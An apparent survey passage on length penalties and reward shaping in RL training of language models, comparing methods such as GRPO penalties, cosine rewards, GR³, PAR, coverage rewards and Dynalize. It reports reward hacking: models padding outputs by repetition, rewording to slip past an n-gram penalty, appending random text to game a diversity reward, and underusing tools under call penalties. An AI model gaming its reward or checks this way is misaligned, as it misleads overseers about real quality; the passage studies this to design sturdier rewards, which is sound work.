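Suppose a model writes two answers to a hard maths problem, a wrong one with 500 tokens and a right one with 4,000. Before any cost, the wrong answer scores 0 and the right one scores 1. In the table, $T$ is an answer's length and $\bar T$ is the average length of the two.

| Rule | Wrong, 500 tokens | Right, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.0003 per token from every answer | −0.15 | −0.20 |
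| Subtract 0.0003 per token from right answers only, up to 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Multiply the score by $1/(1+0.33\,T/\bar T)$ | 0 | 0.63 |

Under the first rule the wrong answer scores higher, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +1 and gives the right answer −1. A price of 0.0001 would rank this pair correctly, but it would fail again if the right answer were more than 10,000 tokens longer than the wrong one. The other two rules never put a wrong answer above a right one. (The second rule needs its maximum of 0.5, because without it the right answer would again score −0.20.)

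Subtracting a per-token penalty from every answer's reward also trains the model to write shorter wrong answers on questions it can't solve. Suppose four wrong answers to the same question have 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. Their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3 however small the penalty is, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the penalty. If the penalty applies only to right answers, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

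Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, prove more generally that subtracting a length penalty makes length affect the advantage even when the answers don't differ in quality. In their experiments, a subtracted penalty quickly shortened the outputs and lowered the task reward at every penalty strength they tried. The subtracted penalties in *DAPO* and *L1* did much less harm, probably because DAPO's is zero until an output nears the limit, and L1-Exact also penalises outputs that are too short.

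When the score is either 0 or 1, multiplying it by a discount penalizes only right answers. But a reward model's scores vary continuously, with no clear line between right and wrong. Li and colleagues tried penalizing only answers that scored above a threshold. At every threshold, the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, and its outputs became shorter than the starting model's. Multiplying needs no threshold because the penalty scales with the score. A 10 percent discount lowers a score of 0.9 by 0.09 and a score of 0.1 by only 0.01.

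Multiplying scores by a length discount is safe only if the scores can't be negative. If a wrong answer scores −1, the discount in the table changes its score to −0.75 at the average length and −0.50 at three times the average, so padding a wrong answer raises its reward. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping scores between 0 and 1.

### When longer wrong answers lose less

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used a reward that gave longer wrong answers a higher score than shorter wrong ones, because they wanted the model to be brief when it could solve a problem and to keep reasoning when it couldn't. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long worked solutions and then trained it with PPO on maths problems. With a plain reward of 1 for a right answer, outputs grew until many hit the length limit, and accuracy fell.

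Their cosine reward moves smoothly between a value $r_0$ for an empty output and a value $r_L$ at the limit $L$:

$$R = r_L + \frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi T}{L}\right)$$

For right answers they set $r_0 = 2$ and $r_L = 1$. For wrong answers they set $r_0 = -10$ and $r_L = 0$. An output that reaches the limit gets −10. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, the rewards are:

| Length in tokens | Right | Wrong |
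|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| 3,584 | 1.9 | −8.5 |
| 7,168 | 1.5 | −5.0 |
| 10,752 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Just under the limit | 1.0 | 0.0 |

These values make an early answer risky. A very short answer has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 83 percent likely to be right. If a short right answer earned 10 points instead of 2, the threshold would be 50 percent. Yeo and colleagues found that outputs got longer as they lowered the reward for right answers relative to the penalty for wrong ones. They compare this to learning to avoid risk.

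The cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable and improved benchmark results. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its outputs on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used "alternatively" less often, a word the researchers counted as a sign that it was trying another approach. On a question the model can't solve, going from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens raises the reward by about 7 points, whatever the extra tokens contain. Yeo and colleagues noticed that the pressure to repeat was strongest when accuracy was low, as one would expect if the reward for long wrong answers caused it.

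They responded with an n-gram repetition penalty, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, here 40. At each token in the output, software checks whether the 40-token run starting there has already appeared. If it has, each token in the run gets a reward of −0.05. PPO can assign rewards to individual tokens, so the penalty applies to the repeated text instead of the whole output.

The researchers also discounted this penalty so that it mainly affected the tokens just before the repetition. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens ahead counts for 37 percent of its value. On MATH-500, accuracy was 55.7 percent without discounting, 58.0 percent with a factor of 0.999 and 57.8 percent with 0.99. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, so the best factor is uncertain.

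With a discount factor of 0.99 on both the reward for the answer and the repetition penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9 percent, from 50.4 percent before reinforcement learning. The model dropped one approach after another when none led quickly to an answer. A discount factor would penalize delay in every output, but this result suggests that it can also discourage the early steps of a long solution.

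The model trained with the repetition penalty wrote shorter outputs and did better on benchmarks. But the penalty applies only to exact copies. A model could avoid it by changing one word in every 39 tokens while repeating the same idea, and doing so would still increase its cosine reward. Yeo and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

### When longer wrong answers lose more

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite failure, length collapse, in which outputs shrink until accuracy falls. The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per question. Right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. A separate weight, $\beta$, set how strongly length affected the reward for wrong answers, and was tested at 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

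They counted a run as collapsed if its average reasoning length fell below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy stayed at least 5 percent below its peak for 200 steps or more. They marked all three runs with $\beta$ above zero as collapsed, along with one of the two runs with $\beta = 0$. The other run remained stable. The table shows MATH-500 results at the end of training, and the lengths include both the reasoning and the final response.

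| Run | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| $\beta = 0$, stable run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| $\beta = 0$, collapsed run | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to a cost that grows with the length of a wrong answer. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the cost slightly but constantly pushes wrong answers to get shorter. In a group with only wrong answers, length alone sets the advantages, so even a tiny cost has its full effect. An advantage in a group of 16 can't exceed about 3.9, though they describe these advantages as growing without limit. All-wrong groups are also uncommon unless the question is very hard. If the model is right 20 percent of the time, all 16 rollouts fail in 2.8 percent of groups.

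The published reward formula doesn't match this explanation. It subtracts $\beta(1-T/L)$ from the reward for a wrong answer, where $T$ is the answer's length and $L$ is the length limit, so short wrong answers lose the most, as in the cosine reward. Either the formula contains an error or the collapse had another cause. The order of the collapses fits the formula as printed. Lee and colleagues mark the start of the collapse at step 600 for $\beta = 0.01$, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10, and a larger $\beta$ could have delayed the collapse if it pushed wrong answers to be longer. With one run per setting, though, the order may be due to chance.

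Three earlier methods also collapsed in their tests. One subtracts $0.3T/L$ from the reward for every answer, so it penalises longer wrong answers more, and it ended at 68.0 percent accuracy with 561 tokens. But another, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, according to the formula in the same paper. The third, ReCut, penalises longer wrong answers less. All three methods, like every run in the table, reward right answers for being short, so this bonus may be a large part of the problem.

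The table has too few runs to separate the two causes. If four of the five trained runs were going to collapse regardless of $\beta$, the one that didn't would have $\beta = 0$ in 40 percent of cases. There is still a good argument for applying the penalty only to right answers, since the model then has no reason to shorten answers to questions it can't solve, but one of the two runs trained this way collapsed anyway.

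Lee and colleagues propose ACOER to make training more stable. It gives only correct answers a bonus, which depends on their length relative to a budget. The budget is 85 percent of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02, rises by 2 percent while accuracy holds and falls by 5 percent when accuracy drops by more than 2 points. The model finished at 88.4 percent accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens. On the hardest problems in that set, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent, so some of the lost reasoning was useful.

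Plain GRPO, with no length penalty, reached 88.8 percent with 4,091 tokens, about a quarter fewer than the original. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model that answers questions about sound recordings shrank its outputs to almost nothing under plain GRPO. Rewarding its reasoning with rubrics, but without a length penalty, made the outputs grow uncontrollably. Length stayed stable only when training used both the rubric reward and a length penalty. A short output therefore isn't proof that the penalty is too high, and the right penalty depends on how much the rest of the reward favours length.

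### Setting the price by comparison with the group

A fixed price per token falls hardest on difficult questions, because they need longer answers. GR³, the method that Li and colleagues propose, multiplies each reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,T/\bar T}$$

where $\bar T$ is the average length of the rollouts for the same question and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An answer of 6,000 tokens keeps the same share of its reward when the group averages 6,000 as an answer of 600 does when the group averages 600.

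The tests used two chat models and a reward model trained on preferences. In the table, the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, but the Arena-Hard scores are not.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
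| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard, whereas GR³ left it almost unchanged. GR³ raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, but most of that gain came from reinforcement learning itself, since GRPO alone reached 90.6. GR³ scored slightly higher with half the tokens, even though any preference for long answers among the judges would have helped GRPO. The clearest sign of length hacking is in the smaller model, whose Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points under GRPO while its length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell by 6.

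The discount in these chat experiments was tiny. With $\alpha = 0.00133$, an answer of twice the average length lost only about 0.13 percent more than one of average length. This may have been enough because, as with the query rewriter in *CoRe*, a small penalty can decide which rollouts rank higher when their other scores are close. For maths, Li and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.33. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 60.1 percent with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 percent and 11,079 tokens under GRPO. On one of two programming benchmarks, GR³ used about a third fewer tokens but scored slightly lower, at 41.6 compared with 42.4.

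A group comparison can go wrong if it uses the spread of lengths instead of the average. An earlier method by Arora and Zanette, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets it out, gives a right answer

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{T-\mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the mean and standard deviation come from right answers to the same question. If two right answers have 500 and 510 tokens, each is one standard deviation from the mean, just as they would be with 500 and 5,000 tokens. The ten extra tokens therefore cost as much as 4,500.

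Li and colleagues found that this method shortened answers to easy questions far too much. After 800 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.0 percent with $\alpha$ at 0.01 and 60.5 percent with $\alpha$ at 0.2, compared with 87.2 percent for GRPO and 88.7 percent for GR³. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it did no worse than GRPO. In one published example, the model answered an easy question with a single line of muddled algebra and got it wrong. The method penalizes length only in correct answers, so this is further evidence that limiting the penalty in this way doesn't prevent over-compression.

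A length penalty can discourage right answers even when every right answer still earns more than every wrong one. *SmartThinker* (2026) points out that GRPO gives a right answer a negative advantage if its reward falls below the group's average. If three right answers get 1, 0.9 and 0.5 after the length penalty and a wrong one gets 0, the average is 0.6, so the update makes the longest right answer less likely. *SmartThinker* sets the penalty separately for each group, low enough that no right answer falls below the average. In this example, reducing the penalty by about 29 percent would be enough.

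If every answer in the group is right, any positive penalty breaks this rule unless it lowers every score equally, because otherwise some answers must fall below the average. GR³ leaves such groups out of training, and requires only that a typical top-scoring answer of average length keep a non-negative advantage. But padding is easiest to remove safely on questions that the model always answers correctly, so these precautions also give up some of the possible reduction in length.

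### A budget at the median

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, use a harsher comparison. Their budget $b$ is the median length of the right answers in each group. A right answer shorter than $b$ earns

$$\min\left(1,\ \cos\frac{\pi T}{2b}+0.8\right)$$

and every other answer earns 0. The cosine is meant to make the penalty gradual, but the reward is 1 up to 87 percent of the median, drops to 0.8 just below it, and then falls straight to 0.

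Zheng and colleagues argue for multiplying the accuracy and length scores because adding them would still give a long right answer 1 point for being right. Multiplying rewards only answers that are both right and short, which they consider a clearer signal. But a long right answer then scores 0, the same as a wrong one. In the example with one short wrong answer and one long right one, the median is the right answer's own length, so both score 0 and the model learns nothing. The same happens on any question that only one rollout gets right.

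The experiments give modest support for multiplying. On Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying kept average accuracy across five benchmarks at 82.8 percent while cutting tokens by 46 percent, compared with 80.8 percent and 42 percent for adding. Only right answers could earn the length reward in either version, so the experiments don't test the more dangerous practice of penalizing wrong answers for length. When the multiplying version used a constant of 0.4 or 1.0 instead of 0.8, accuracy was 79.8 or 81.2 percent, so the constant mattered about as much as whether to multiply or add.

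The median budget adapts better than a fixed one. With a fixed budget of 12,000 tokens, accuracy was 82.1 percent but tokens fell by only 12 percent, because many answers already met the budget. The median keeps falling as answers get shorter, so training continues to favour shorter answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell only from 85.2 percent before training to 84.6 percent after 16 steps, but it dropped sharply after step 20. Zheng and colleagues therefore stop training early. GR³ also compares answers with a moving average, but its milder discount allowed 1,000 steps of maths training without a similar drop.

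### Charging for tool calls

Developers also penalize tool calls and web searches, which take time and often cost money. OTC, a method from 2025, adds a penalty for tool use to the reward. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), OTC compares the number of calls in each rollout with the fewest in any correct rollout from the same group.

Accounts of OTC's results differ. A survey, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), says OTC reduces redundant calls without making answers less accurate. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC consistently loses accuracy, including a 14.2 percent drop in exact matches in one case. That comparison isn't quite fair, since OTC's results came from runs that allowed up to three calls per question, while *AdaTIR* allowed one. Still, the disagreement is reason enough to check accuracy separately on hard questions, where a missing call is most likely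 to matter.

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) provides more direct evidence that penalizing tool calls can make models use tools too little. It trained a model to answer questions about images using search, and tested a call penalty taken from an earlier system. With this penalty, the model became "tool-shy" and searched too little on difficult benchmarks. Other versions of the reward led to overuse. Without feedback on individual steps, the model called tools as much as possible, and with a poorly designed step reward it searched on nearly every question.

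*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) suggests that a strong penalty is especially risky early in training. Suppose a search initially raises the chance of a right answer by only 5 percentage points, because the model writes poor queries, but would raise it by 40 points after practice. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, the untrained model does better by not searching, so it never gets that practice. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but a per-item penalty can similarly lead a model to stop producing items before it learns to produce accurate ones.

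Several methods therefore penalize only calls that seem unnecessary. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes every search if the model can answer the question without one, and otherwise only searches beyond the number in the shortest successful attempt. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest calls that have led to a right answer for each question so far in training, and reduces the reward for calls beyond that number.

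A lucky guess can make this baseline too low. Suppose a yes-or-no question needs a search, but 10 percent of rollouts skip it and guess, and half of those guesses are right. A group of eight rollouts then has a 34 percent chance of containing a right answer with no searches. Over ten such groups, the chance rises to 98 percent. If the lowest search count remains the baseline for the rest of training, every search on that question would then count as waste. *CARE-PO* raises a related concern about OTC, whose baseline shifts as the policy changes.

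Models could also avoid a penalty on calls by putting more work into each one, just as they can pack several facts into one list item. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) prevents one version of this. Its model can make several calls in one step, but the penalty counts calls instead of steps, so grouping calls doesn't reduce it. The penalty applies only to calls beyond the number in a reference solution plus an allowance that grows with the task. A single call can still do more work, such as a search query that combines three questions or a program that does three calculations. No experiment seems to have tested whether penalizing calls leads models to put more work into each one.

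A model penalized for each tool call might also replace calls with longer reasoning, which the penalty doesn't cover. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that the strongest models in its comparison thought longer between calls and made fewer of them, and that over 70 percent of their calls succeeded. Weaker models made frequent calls after little thought, and more of those calls failed. Replacing calls with reasoning may therefore be an improvement, but this comparison doesn't show what happens when a penalty causes the change. A model that reasons from memory instead of searching could give an outdated answer, so a developer who penalizes calls should track accuracy and reasoning length as well as the number of calls.

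## Can a reward be built so that extra output earns nothing?

Caps, budgets and costs restrain output that the rest of the reward still encourages. A developer can instead change the reward so that an extra sentence or item adds nothing to it. Researchers have tried rewards that level off, rewards that give credit only for new content, and penalties that a language model writes during training as exploits appear.

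### Rewards that level off

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a training reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then flatten. One reason is that high reward-model scores are less reliable. When they converted the scores into predicted win rates against a reference answer, predictions above about 0.8 no longer matched a separate judge's verdicts. Very large rewards also make it harder to train the second network PPO uses as a baseline.

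Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

$$r_{\rm RL} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\rm ref})}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and $r_{\rm ref}$ is its score for an answer from the starting model. An answer that matches the reference gets 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, so the second pair of points adds much less than the first.

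The experiments tested the two principles separately on a 2-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Lowering a hard ceiling on the reward reduced the reward model's score but raised the win rate. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same two effects. A reward curve that started flat and then rose abruptly led to low win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

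The table compares PAR with some of the other methods tested. The win rates are against the starting model and are corrected for length.

| Method | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unchanged reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| *ODIN* | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Clipping around the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
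| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping also limits the reward, but its upper limit rises with the policy's average score, which probably explains why clipping failed. *ODIN*, which separates length from quality within the reward model, did far worse here than in its developers' tests.

Win rates near zero mean that these runs had broken down completely. PAR helped mainly by preventing this, and Fu and colleagues say it did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Every method in the table, including PAR, also subtracted a penalty from answers above a length limit, so the results don't show that levelling off the reward controls length by itself. PAR also weakens this penalty. If an answer scores 6 points above the reference, a one-point length penalty lowers its reward only from 0.998 to 0.993.

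### Why a tiny gain can still matter

A smooth curve that levels off never becomes completely flat, so a longer answer that scores slightly higher still ranks higher. Suppose four answers are equally good, but each has one more paragraph of padding than the last and the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Padding paragraphs | Score above reference | PAR reward | Advantage, raw score | Advantage, PAR |
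|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.9975 | −1.34 | −1.43 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.9980 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.9983 | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 0.9986 | +1.34 | +1.25 |

PAR shrinks the spread of the rewards more than 500-fold, but GRPO divides by that spread, so the incentive to pad is about as strong as before. The logarithmic detail term in the factuality reward has the same weakness when the other terms are equal.

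Software adds a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 reduces the advantages in the example by only about a fifth. If all four answers scored another 2 points, it would reduce them by about two thirds.

A hard ceiling of 5 instead gives all four answers exactly 5, so every advantage is zero. If only one falls short, even by a hundredth of a point, its advantage is −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The ceiling also stops the model from learning about real improvements above it.

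Another solution is not to divide by the spread, as in Dr. GRPO. The advantages in the example then stay between −0.0006 and +0.0005, whereas the same 0.2-point gaps starting at the reference score would give advantages of up to about 0.07. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when a reward model supplied the scores, because the division magnified noise. Removing it made little difference on maths problems with a reward of 0 or 1.

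Fu and colleagues' GRPO results fit this explanation, since their version divides by the spread. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unchanged reward. With PAR it also fell, ending near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B, the unchanged reward finished slightly ahead of PAR. Fu and colleagues instead argue that PAR has a smaller effect because GRPO has no second network to stabilise. A GRPO run without the division would help separate the two explanations.

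### Credit only for what is new

A coverage reward gives credit for each wanted point once, however many items mention it. Suppose a user asks for the side effects of a medicine, and the reference list contains nausea, headache, dizziness and dry mouth. Coverage $C$ is the share of that list that the output mentions. The marginal contribution of an item $a$ to an existing list $S$ is

$$C(S\cup\{a\})-C(S)$$

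| Item added | Coverage so far | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Headache | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Feeling sick | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hair loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dizziness | 0.75 | 0.25 |

"Feeling sick" repeats nausea, so it adds nothing to the score. "Hair loss" is wrong, but including it doesn't lower the score. Coverage is a form of recall, so a model gains nothing by paraphrasing but can still gain by guessing.

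In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read another language model's internal activations and list the instructions that model had been given. The reward is coverage of those instructions minus 0.4 times the share of listed instructions that are wrong.

The penalty depends on the share of listed instructions that are wrong, so a model can shrink it by adding paraphrases of correct ones. Suppose there are four true instructions, and the model lists all four plus a wrong one. Its reward is 1 − 0.4 × 1/5, or 0.92. If it adds a paraphrase of a correct instruction, the wrong share falls to 1/6 and the reward rises to about 0.93.

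Gressel and colleagues also limit the number of items, to keep the model from padding the list with paraphrases. A list loses 0.15 for each item above one and a half times the reference number, so a seventh item in this example would lower the reward to 0.79. A matching penalty for very short lists discourages the model from packing many instructions into one item.

Duplicates are easier to detect when the items are names. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recommend films, books and music to Reddit users. Each list has 20 places, and a recommendation earns credit only if it matches a suggestion from the original replies and doesn't repeat an earlier line. Its version of GRPO compares lists one position at a time, so a repeated recommendation gets a negative advantage if other lists have a correct one in that position.

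Li and colleagues still used small length rewards and a cap of 320 tokens, or 384 for books, to keep lists near 20 items. They also tested a reward equal to the share of users who had suggested a title. Dividing by the spread of the rewards can then give a title suggested by one of 40 users the same advantage as one suggested by all 40. One run with this reward and no length control became unstable after about 850 steps, while a different model trained well with both the reward and length control.

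*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides credit among the items in an output using the Shapley value, which averages each item's contribution over every possible order. If one of five candidate answers is right, it gets 5 points. If a second is also right, each gets 2.5, and wrong answers get none. A copy of the right answer adds nothing to the total, but its tokens still get more credit than those of a new wrong guess. Giving all the credit to the first mention would avoid this.

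### When the duplicate check is weak

If the reward credits each point on a fixed reference list only once, a paraphrase can't earn credit again, even when the check for duplicates misses it. Without such a list, the reward depends on checking whether each item differs from the earlier ones. Suppose each new item earns a point, and the check wrongly counts 10 percent of rewordings as new. Thirty rewordings then earn 3 points on average. Training also favours the kinds of rewording that the check misses, so the check's error rate may rise.

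*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for correct answers to school maths problems and for differences between its responses. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses more different. The researchers then reduced the diversity reward for responses whose meaning was far from the question's, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text). The model switched to random text superficially related to the question.

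*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives its diversity bonus only to correct answers and limits the size of that bonus. The first rule alone wouldn't have prevented the maths exploit, because the responses that used it already contained the correct answer. The limit would at least reduce the bonus that random text could earn.

### Penalties written during training

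In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) add penalties as exploits appear during training instead of trying to anticipate every exploit. Every five training steps, their method, Dynalize, gives a large language model 32 rollouts and their reward-model scores. The model looks for bad habits in high-scoring rollouts and can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every rollout, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize drops a penalty when no checked rollout triggers it any more.

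A 35-billion-parameter model was trained for 200 steps on two tasks. One was writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model only | Stories, Dynalize |
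|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Final checkpoint | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward-model score near the end | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Dynalize reached higher quality with lower reward-model scores. The model that wrote the penalties also judged these benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when two other models rescored the counselling conversations, Dynalize's lead near the end of training was at least as large.

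Penalties for verbosity and repetition were prominent. In counselling, they applied to restating the patient's words at length, asking several questions at once and giving unrequested explanations. In stories, they applied to excessive length, repeated plot patterns and endings that continued after the story was over. Other exploits had little to do with length. Without penalties, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

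By the end of training, the counselling model trained without penalties triggered more than four criteria per reply, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize. The most common habits became rarer but didn't disappear. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, describe some form of unrequested explanation. The habit may have kept returning in forms that earlier penalties didn't cover, or the penalty writer may have described the same behaviour more than once.

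Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs that favoured replies without the penalised habits, then restarted training. Quality again rose and then fell. One new exploit was an extremely short reply, such as "Night." The new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) instead changes the reward on a schedule, adding a new criterion every 100 steps and giving it half the total weight. On a story benchmark, the resulting model beat the starting model 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for a model trained on a fixed rubric. The method also compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately, so the changing criteria may not account for the whole gain. A planned schedule is simpler than Dynalize, but it can't respond to unexpected exploits.

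### Cost, judges and the need for a cap

The three approaches differ widely in cost and in what the policy could exploit.

| Approach | Extra work | Remaining weakness | Limit still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Score one reference answer per prompt | The reward model's errors | Penalty above a length limit |
| Coverage in *PRISM* | Write reference lists and match every rollout to them | False matches and diluted penalties | Range for the number of items |
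| Dynalize | Check every rollout and regularly write new penalties | Exploits that the penalties or the checker miss | Limits written into the penalties |

PAR takes the least work, but it only reduces the effect of a bad score and doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. Coverage depends least on a general judgment of quality, because the judge only has to match items to a list. But someone has to write that list, which is rarely possible for open-ended questions. Dynalize suits such questions better, but with 512 rollouts per step, it needed about 100,000 checks in 200 steps. It also can't penalise an exploit until the model starts using it.

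None of these experiments shows that a cap is unnecessary. Dynalize even produced its own limits, with one penalty for stories well over 2,000 words and another for replies with more than one question. Like an ordinary cap, the length penalty could penalise a story that needs to be that long. It also subtracts 0.5 whether a story has 3,000 words or 6,000, so a separate length limit would still be useful for the longest outputs.
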